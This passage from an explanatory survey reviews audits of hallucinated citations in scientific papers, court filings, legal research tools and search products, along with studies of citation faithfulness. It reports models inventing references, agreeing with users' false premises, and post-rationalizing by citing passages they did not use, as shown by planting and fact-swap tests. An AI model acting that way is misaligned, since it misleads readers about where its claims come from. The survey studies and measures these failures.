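| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

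The estimate of 146,932 for all of 2025 assumes that the trend continued after August, when the data end. The researchers analysed only a tenth of the PubMed Central papers and scaled up the result, so nearly two-thirds of the August total depends on that sample.

Zhao and colleagues call the estimate conservative because they count only titles that do not exist. They miss real titles with invented authors, and invented titles that several papers have already copied. The estimate could still be too high if ordinary mismatches have become more common since 2022, for example because authors more often cite work too new to be in the databases. This is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because unmatched references are more common in papers whose wording suggests heavy use of AI and in fields where such wording is common.

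Journals catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv papers that had unmatched references, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. None of these figures is an error rate for an AI system, because they count only the invented references that remained after authors had chosen and perhaps checked what to cite. They are also shares of all references, including those that people found without AI. The method has trouble with specialised publications and with fields whose citations omit titles. It also can't detect when a real source doesn't support the claim, a problem that Zhao and colleagues consider more widespread.

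Another large audit found a much lower rate. Researchers at Columbia University identified 4,046 likely fake references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about one in 24,000, compared with an estimated one in 370 for PubMed Central. One reason is that the Columbia figure covers January 2023 to February 2026, which includes a period when fabrication was rare. Another is that the Columbia audit verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). An invented reference is probably less likely to have one. Both audits show the rate rising. In the Columbia data, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

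### Court cases without a denominator

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, typically fake citations. In May 2025, The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* reported 129 cases. Vaquill (2026) reports that the database listed 2,184 by 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

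The list shows that invented citations reach courts and lets readers look up what happened in each case. It cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and other litigants prepare with AI. Charlotin warns in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not cover all fake citations in court filings. It includes a case only if someone notices the problem and the court discusses it, except for some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

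The 17-fold increase could therefore reflect wider use of AI, closer checking by judges and opposing lawyers, or more careless filings. If the number of filings prepared with AI tripled while the share with an invented citation halved, the number of cases would still rise by 50%.

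## Audits of search and research products

Unlike Charlotin's list of court cases, an audit can provide an error rate, because the testers choose the questions, put them to a live product and grade all the answers, including the good ones.

Besides a language model, a live product has its own index, search component and instructions, and sometimes software that adds or removes citations. Testing the whole product includes failures in all of these. In *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, researchers questioned six models with web search every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, using BBC News reports in six languages. A model could fail because the question contained a mistaken name, because search returned a document that lacked the necessary facts, or because the model was poor at reading the document's language.

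Auditors give up much of the control that a benchmark offers. The web changes, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. The auditor may see which documents the product retrieved, but usually not which passages the model received. The company can also change the product at any time. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers from LexisNexis's assistant changed during their study, but could not tell whether the company's software or the underlying model had caused this.

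Companies can also restrict auditors' access to their products. LexisNexis's terms prohibit automated queries, so the researchers pasted in every question by hand. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to one of its tools and granted it only after the first results came out. Running an audit reveals the questions to the company, which could then correct those answers without fixing the cause of the errors.

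### Four search engines in 2023

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) tested Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat on 1,450 questions from 12 sources, including seven kinds of Google query, how-to searches, debate topics and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. They also monitored the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and put new questions to the engines as soon as people posted them, before a search engine could index the replies.

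An annotator first rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 without seeing the citations, then opened the cited pages and applied the AIS test to each sentence. Every statement about the world needed a citation, even an obvious one like "The Pope is Catholic". On a sample that three people annotated, pairs of annotators agreed about support 82% of the time.

| Engine | Citation recall | Citation precision | Helpfulness |
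|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

Almost nine in ten of YouChat's sentences lacked full citation support, yet annotators rated its answers the most helpful. Across the engines, helpfulness and citation precision correlated at −0.96. Liu, Zhang and Liang conclude that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it can be reproduced from the four pairs of averages in the table. It shows that engines with better citations had lower helpfulness ratings, but not that an engine's more helpful answers had worse citations than its other answers.

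They attribute this to some engines copying more than others. Bing Chat's sentences were the closest to the text of the pages they cited. A copied sentence is almost always supported by its source, but it may not be relevant to the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied and accurately cited statements about biological evolution, which did not address the question.

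Average recall also depended heavily on the type of question. It was 63.4% for Google queries with a short factual answer and 44.3% for the All Souls essay questions, which no single web page is likely to answer. The products date from early 2023, so these percentages can't be used to judge current search engines, but the effect of question type is likely to persist.

### Two hundred questions for legal research tools

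A legal search tool has to find sources that are still valid law in the right jurisdiction among many that look similar. Magesh and colleagues tested three tools that answer from legal databases: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, they tested GPT-4 without giving it any documents.

They wrote or collected 202 questions:

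- 80 on general legal research, including bar exam questions
- 70 on law that varies between courts or has changed over time
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion
- 22 with a false premise.

The researchers registered the questions publicly on 22 March 2024, when they had run only one of them, so they could not keep only the questions that produced bad answers. They tested Lexis+ AI, Ask Practical Law AI and GPT-4 over the following month, and Westlaw's tool in late May.

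Legally trained graders decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal. For correct answers, they then decided whether the citations supported the main claims. The table shows how the two decisions combine for the question "Does the Constitution protect a right to same sex marriage?"

| Answer | Correctness | Groundedness | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
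| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| "I cannot answer that question" | Refusal | Not graded | Incomplete |
| No | Incorrect | Not graded | Hallucinated |

An independent grader relabelled 48 answers using only the written instructions and chose the same final label 85.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. This agreement was much higher than that between GPT-4o and the TREC assessors, although the TREC labels applied to single sentences.

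The last column of the results leaves out incomplete answers. It is calculated from the rounded percentages in the other columns.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but far too often for a lawyer to skip checking their answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had about the same overall hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only articles by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers and not the case law itself, usually gave no complete answer. When it did give one, the answer was wrong or wrongly sourced nearly half the time. Without a separate count of incomplete answers, the two tools would have looked equally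 reliable.

With 202 questions, the margin of error on the overall hallucination rates is five to seven points, so chance does not explain Westlaw's higher rate. Length may explain part of it, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's at its own error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26% instead of 17%, which would account for roughly half of the gap.

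#### Where the legal answers went wrong

The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare those documents with the answers and infer likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause, share of hallucinated answers | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply, for example because a later court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
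| Model misread or misreasoned from the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Model agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's main problem was search. Its answer about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. Westlaw more often found useful documents but described them incorrectly. It reported that a court had recognised players' intellectual property in the game *Second Life*, when the court was only describing the defendant company's announcement. It also stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision, which no state court can do on a question of federal law.

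Some of these errors would be hard to detect on a benchmark with fixed documents. Lexis+ AI answered that a Missouri law made unauthorised sleeping on state land a misdemeanor. It cited a real case that describes the law, but the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case. A judge model given only the passage describing the law could reasonably label the answer as supported. Magesh and colleagues count it as hallucinated because they ask whether the source supports the claim as a statement of current law.

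Westlaw sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software adds citations after the model writes the answer and omits cases that Westlaw has flagged as no longer good law. If so, a feature meant to keep out bad citations also hides the flags that would warn users about the claims that most need checking.

The tools did best on questions with false premises, partly because a refusal that mentioned finding no relevant sources counted as correct there. Errors were common in the other categories, including ordinary bar exam questions.

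#### How far the legal results reach

Before the study, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". After the tests, LexisNexis described its promise more narrowly, saying that it covered linked citations and was not a promise of perfection. It also released a new version of its tool, to which the results do not apply.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately made the questions difficult, and they do not present their error rates as typical of lawyers' queries. Only the companies know what lawyers normally ask. The study is strong evidence against the claim that these tools had eliminated hallucinations, since hard questions are the ones lawyers need to research. It is weaker evidence of how often routine queries go wrong, and it does not measure whether a flawed answer still saves time as a starting point.

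### Three rounds of questions and the full text of the sources

Grading by hand limited the legal study to a few hundred questions. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) automates the grading and extends it to whole conversations. It starts from 950 opening questions: 250 on law, 250 on scientific research, 250 on medical guidelines and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions come from the study of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw. After each of the first two answers, another model generates a follow-up question based on the conversation, so every conversation has three turns. Each question includes an instruction to cite sources.

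To limit the cost, they used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-programming fields and sampled five claims from every answer. The judge then works through four steps:

1. It extracts a claim and the source that the answer cites for it.
2. It searches the web up to five times, until it has enough evidence.
3. It downloads the full text of the most useful pages, including PDFs, and selects the relevant parts.
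4. It decides whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A failure on either counts as a hallucination.

Checking claims against the full text of a cited source matters because a search result or abstract can make an inaccurate claim look plausible. For example, a model cited a real paper on the SimpleQA test and claimed that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper specifies that answers must not change over time.

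Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that do not exist. The programming rate is the share of answers that contain at least one. The overall average therefore combines three per-claim rates with one per-answer rate.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
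| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of the configurations tested. Search halved its average rate, mostly because of the research and medical questions. Search did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with programming, where rates rose slightly, possibly by chance. The table has no Gemini model with search because the judge could not open the links that Google's search service returned.

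For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report two error rates: how often the source did not exist or did not match its description, and how often it did not support the claim. With search, the first rate fell from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5. The second fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5. Search therefore removed most of the nonexistent or misdescribed sources, but many of the remaining citations led to real sources that did not support the claims.

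Claude cited more encyclopedia pages, and GPT cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a link. Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference in support. A system might therefore score better by citing a simple summary it can read instead of the original paper, even though a researcher may prefer the paper.

Errors in one answer can carry over into the next. In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates rose over the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. In programming, hallucination rates fell, perhaps because the follow-up questions became narrower. A test with only one question per conversation would miss both effects.

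The judge agreed with people on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was correct and 87.9% of decisions about whether it supported the claim. Two people working separately agreed on 92.5% of the support decisions. But this check covered only about 120 claims from ten research answers, so it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on law or medicine.

The 33.0% for Opus 4.5 on legal questions is not comparable with Westlaw's 33%, even though the question sets overlap. The Opus figure is a share of claims, while the Westlaw figure is a share of answers. If each claim in a five-claim answer independently had a 33% chance of being hallucinated, 87% of such answers would contain at least one hallucination. The grading also differs, because the automated judge checks what a source contains, while the legal graders also checked whether the source was still good law.

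### Error rates from users' own conversations

A product's developer can see what people ask it, which an outside auditor has to guess. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives error rates for conversations in which the model could browse the web. The table pairs each GPT-5 model with the model it replaced, as listed in OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
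|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first column counts incorrect claims, while the second counts responses with at least one major error. A typical GPT-5 thinking response contained about 7.5 claims. If 4.5% of claims were wrong and the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one error. Only 4.8% contained a major one. Some errors probably occurred together, and others were presumably too minor to count. These figures don't show how many responses were free of errors. They also measure false claims, not unsupported citations.

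OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) used three sets of more demanding prompts. The first represents ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, the second consists of conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access checked each response for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rates were over 60% lower on the third set and roughly 30% lower on the other two.

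A 60% relative reduction could be a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%, so the remaining risk is unknown. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these prompts do not reflect how common errors are in ordinary use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's next major model, reports results only on flagged conversations. It measures how often the model makes any factual error and how often it repeats the error the user flagged. Both measures are useful because a model can avoid a known mistake and still make a new one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The card gives the same warning about ordinary use.

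### One product, three error rates

A product's measured error rate depends on whether the test questions are typical, deliberately hard, or chosen because an earlier answer was wrong. Suppose 90% of the questions people ask a product are routine and it gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 40% of them wrong. Suppose also that when a question is repeated, the chance of an error is the same whether or not the first answer was right. The product would then get 5.8% of typical questions wrong, 40% of hard ones, and about 28% of those it had answered wrongly before.

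| Questions in the test | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% | 5.8% |
| Hard only | 40% | 40% |
| Previously answered wrongly | 0.31 × 2% + 0.69 × 40% | 28% |

The last row follows from the first. In 1,000 typical questions, the product makes 58 errors, 40 on hard questions and 18 on routine ones, so hard questions account for 69% of the errors. The error rate varies sevenfold across the rows even though the product is the same.

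Testing on one product's past failures can also distort a comparison with another product. A second product might have the same overall error rate of 5.8%, but a different tenth of the questions may be hard for it. On the first product's failures, the second would be wrong only about 3% of the time, compared with 28% for the first. The second would look much better, although the two are equally reliable for a typical user.

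Some of this bias may affect OpenAI's results on flagged conversations, because those conversations came from users of its earlier models. The bias is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar reduction on the conversations chosen because they contained many facts.

The choice of questions also helps explain why published rates differ so much. GPT-5.2 thinking with search had a hallucination rate of 38.2% in HalluHard, while OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the older GPT-5 thinking's claims were incorrect. The newer model is unlikely to be worse, because it did better than the older one in HalluHard when neither had search. The difference probably comes from HalluHard's harder questions and stricter rule, under which a true claim fails if its source does not support it.

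### Asking the same question again

A search product may give a different answer with different sources each time a user asks the same question. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) measured how much the sources change. Sielinski works at a company, IQRush, and wrote the study for marketers who track how often AI products cite their websites.

A language model generated 200 questions on each of three topics: bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins. Sielinski put them to Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity once a day for nine days, and compared the websites cited in every pair of answers to the same question. The measure of overlap is

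overlap = websites cited in both answers ÷ websites cited in either answer.

If one answer cites websites A, B and C and the next cites B, C and D, they share two of the four websites, so the overlap is 0.5.

| Product | Median overlap | Pairs with identical websites | Pairs with no website in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.29–0.31 | 0.1% or less | 0.4–1.6% |
| SearchGPT | 0.33–0.40 | 5–8% | 6–9% |
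| Perplexity | 0.50 | 3–5% | 1–2% |

The ranges cover the three topics. Two answers from Perplexity typically shared half of the websites they cited, while two from Gemini shared less than a third. The overlap between individual pages would be lower, because two answers can cite different pages on the same website.

Changes on the web do not seem to be the main reason the sources vary. Sielinski also asked the running-gear questions every ten minutes for about four hours, and the sources still varied, with *Runner's World* receiving between 5.3% and 7.7% of Gemini's citations. The cited pages themselves remained largely the same.

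This does not show that the answers were unreliable, because Sielinski did not check whether the sources supported them. Two different websites may both support the same correct statement. But an auditor who checks the citations in one answer learns little about the citations the next user will see.

An auditor can respond by repeating each question or by asking more questions. For an average error rate, more questions are usually the better use of the same effort. With n questions and r answers to each, the variance of the measured rate is

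(variance between questions + variance between repeated answers ÷ r) ÷ n.

Repeating the questions reduces only the second part, while adding questions reduces both. For the product in the example above, with typical questions, the 95% margins of error are

- 200 questions, asked once: 3.2 points either way
- 200 questions, asked five times each: 2.0 points
- 1,000 questions, asked once: 1.4 points.

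The last two require grading the same number of answers. Repeats are necessary for judging a single question, for example to check whether a company has fixed a reported error. If a product gets a question wrong 40% of the time, a single retest will come out right 60% of the time even if nothing has changed. The product would get five retests in a row right only about 8% of the time.

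## Testing whether the model used the source it cites

An audit can establish that a cited page supports an answer, but not that the product got the answer from that page. Suppose the Eskerby system answers that the county would pay half of the library's repair bill, and cites the council minutes (C). It may have taken the fact from the minutes, or it may have learned the fact in training, written the answer, and then picked a passage that agreed.

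Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call the latter post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document is among those the model retrieved
- the document supports the statement
- the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Support scoring tests only whether the cited source supports the claim. Reading the answer and the source can't show whether the model used that source. In one example, a user asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the documents names Berlin. The model could write the same sentence with the same citation whether it used the document or relied on what it learned in training, so neither a person nor a judge model could tell the two cases apart from the output. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the documents and run the model again,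 or examine its internals.

Wallat and colleagues consider citations unfaithful by design in post-hoc systems, which add them to a finished answer. Whether citations are faithful is an open question for models that write them along with the answer.

### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained for RAG. Given five passages, it predicts which are relevant and which to cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. The questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test has four steps:

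1. The model answers a question and cites its passages.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage among its documents.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

Adding two words to a passage on another subject does not make it evidence about penguins, so Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a model that cites the passage is matching words rather than reporting where its answer came from.

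| Passage that received the phrase | Share of tests in which the model cited it |
|---|---|
| Relevant to the question but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before, for something else | 55% |
| Random | 12% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 57% of the citations" is the highest of three, all from documents that the researchers had altered to provoke the error. The three figures cover only the reruns in which the original phrase reappeared, about two-thirds of the total. They are not estimates of how often Command R+ cites an unused source when the documents are unaltered. Command R+ can also cite several passages for one phrase, so in some of these cases it may have added the altered passage while still citing the original.

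### The same test without the planted words

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test on a much smaller open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so the model could not cite the altered passage without dropping the original. They planted four consecutive words from the answer and then looked at the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one.

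When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about Ledger. The words "Heath Ledger plays the" were then added to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

A model might sometimes cite the other passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control:

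effect of planting = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them.

The table gives the results for Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the words | With the words | Without them | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but not cited | 52 of 371 (14.0%) | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Swapped in from another question | 40 of 371 (10.8%) | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
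| Already cited for another sentence | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 (100%) | −15.9 |

The control for uncited passages is necessarily zero. Removing the planted words restores the original context, and because the model always chose the most likely next word, it then repeats its original answer.

For passages that the answer already cited, the control is 100%, because the count in that row includes a citation anywhere in the answer. The raw rates, which ranged from 79% to 90% across four question sets, therefore reflect only how the researchers chose the passages. Without the control, they would look like evidence of widespread post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence in question, planting had an effect of 11 to 20 points, but only one question set had enough cases for a reliable estimate.

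In the main variant, with uncited passages, the effect also varied widely between datasets. It was 14.8 points on HAGRID and 9.1 on QAMPARI, which both use Wikipedia, but only 2.9 on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan measured how often a planted phrase attracts the citation, though they summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. Their study differs from the original in the model, the prompt, the choice of phrase and the citation rule, any of which could explain the gap between 14% and 57%.

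### Training on correct answers

Developers often train search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. To test whether this training also improves citations, Khan and Bhuyan ran the main variant on three agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model. The table gives the share of claims for which each model cited the planted passage.

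| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent was significantly more faithful than the base model. R-Search was significantly less faithful on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). That result is tentative because the difference was not significant when the researchers used passages from other questions or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

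The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about seven percentage points. On Natural Questions, that would mean halving the base model's rate of 14%, so a fall to 10% could easily have gone unnoticed. On RAGTruth, the base model's rate was too low to fall by that much. The results are good evidence against a large benefit from this training, but not against a modest one.

The agents had also learned to search in several steps, but the researchers gave them five fixed passages to hold the evidence constant. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The study did not include a model trained on the same data without reinforcement learning, so it cannot isolate the effect of the reward.

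It would have been surprising if this reward had improved citations, since an agent earns full marks for a correct answer whatever it cites. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running the planting test during training and penalising a model whose citation follows the planted words. *SelfCite* (2025) describes a reward based on how likely the model is to write a statement with different parts of the context:

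- necessity = likelihood with the full context − likelihood without the cited sentences
- sufficiency = likelihood with only the cited sentences − likelihood with the full context.

Adding the two cancels the full-context terms, so the reward is the likelihood with only the cited sentences minus the likelihood without them. This reward is highest when the model cites the sentences that its statement depends on. The planting penalty is less direct, because a model could avoid it by learning to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage.

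### Tracing a citation inside Llama

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant document of similar structure. They prompted the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

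They then used activation patching, which copies the model's internal values at one point in one run into the other run. After each copy, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which begins a citation, to a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. If d is that preference, then

score = (d after patching − d with the irrelevant document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the irrelevant document).

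A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means that it had no effect.

No single component controlled citing. In the example, the first layer added information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and later layers carried it to the same word in the question. Changing the internal values at "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. Many components in the middle layers then contributed. Disrupting one of them removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single component typically recovered only 10% to 30%. The model's representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing depends heavily on a shallow check for the same name in the document and the question.

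Van Dort and Heuss restored over 90% of missing citations when they strengthened, by a fifth, the components they had found. Weakening a more strictly selected subset removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions, which require several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components therefore matter beyond the original setting, although such answers remained rare. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, but van Dort and Heuss did not test whether the model was relying more on the documents.

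Van Dort and Heuss suggest that the model may choose citations by a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They did not trace how the model produces answers, so they cannot say how much the two processes overlap. They studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and leave open whether larger models or models trained for RAG work the same way.

Results from a second Llama model are a reason for caution. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) compared supported and unsupported citations by the same 8B model and a 3B model. In both, supported citations came with stronger activity in the layers thought to store knowledge from training, so a strong contribution from memory is not a sign of a bad citation. When the 3B model's citations were supported, this activity also pointed in a similar direction to the information from the documents. In the 8B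 model, two of three statistical methods found the same pattern, but the most accurate one found the opposite. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as a change of strategy with model size, but it may only show that the pattern is unstable.

### What a moved citation leaves open

The planting test shows that surface wording can determine which passage a model cites, but it doesn't show that the model didn't use the original source. In the Heath Ledger example, only the citation changed. Models choose what to write and what to cite separately, so the model may have taken the name from Ledger's article both times and attached the wrong number the second time. An unchanged citation doesn't show that the model used the cited passage either, because a model can answer from memory and still cite the same passage in both runs.

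Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the altered passage may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since planting the claim puts its words in that passage. They did not check by hand how many cases fit this explanation. Wallat and colleagues also note that their own test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer, which they could not verify without examining the model's internals.

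A more direct test changes the fact instead of the wording. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false value throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, but if it repeats the original value, they label the claim as coming from memory. When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B gave that year too. When they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it gave the original date, 1037, but still cited two of the passages.

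| Model | Claims from memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% |

The four models with at least 3 billion parameters cited a source for between 89% and 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for their other claims. Still, most claims followed the passages, even in Llama 3.1 8B, the model that van Dort and Heuss examined. A model can therefore choose its citations by a shallow rule and still depend on the passages for its answers.

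A model that can answer from memory may still rely on the passages it is given. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims. When given the altered passages, it followed them for 191 of those claims (87%).

The rates depend on how believable the false value is. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model that rejects an absurd date may have read the passage carefully. In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value but added that the source seemed wrong. The test also creates a conflict between the passage and the model's memory that is usually absent. When the two agree, either could have been enough to produce the answer, and changing the passage afterwards cannot show which one did.

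Small oversights can badly distort these tests. Abbas and colleagues at first left the original values in the passage titles, where the model could still read them. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

They also found that entailment classifiers could not tell which claims the model had made from memory, and argue that this is inevitable because a model picks a citation that agrees with what it wrote. That explanation does not fit their own experiment, in which the passages no longer contained the value from memory. The classifiers missed a plain contradiction that a careful reader would have caught. The explanation does hold for ordinary documents, where the cited passage supports the claim, so a support check cannot show whether the claim came from memory.

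Another option is to delete the cited evidence. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz, 2026) tested an agent that explores a knowledge graph, a network of linked entries about people, places and things, on 25 questions that its language model had failed to answer on its own. Removing the entries that the agent cited cut its accuracy from 76% to 36%, whereas accuracy was 84% when the same number of random entries were removed. The cited evidence was therefore often necessary. It was also incomplete, since the agent visited about 12 entries per question and cited about two. Removing the visited but uncited entries lowered accuracy to 68%, a difference of only two questions. Because the experiment excluded questions that the model could answer from memory, it provides little evidence about the cases in which post-rationalization is most likely.

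### Whether faithfulness matters to someone who checks

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish a source that supports a statement from a source that caused the model to produce it. A reader who wants to know whether the county agreed to pay half of the repair bill needs the first kind of source. Reliable council minutes that record the agreement are equally good evidence whether the model consulted them before or after writing the statement.

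Insisting on faithfulness could even lead to worse citations. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia et al., 2025) compared systems that cite while writing with systems that add citations afterwards. Human raters found that the cited sources backed every claim in 78% of the post-hoc answers, compared with 69% of the answers cited during writing. These averages combine several methods, one of which used a different language model, so timing may not explain the difference. On a fact-checking dataset, citing while writing produced more accurate citations (94% against 75%) but found far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). The post-hoc design may still be better for readers who intend to check the sources.

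Khan and Bhuyan object that post-rationalization defeats the check a careful reader would make, but their example does not show this, because a reader would find Ledger's name in the plot summary only if someone had planted it there. With ordinary documents, a reader who checks a passage attached after the fact will either find evidence for the claim or see that the passage does not support it.

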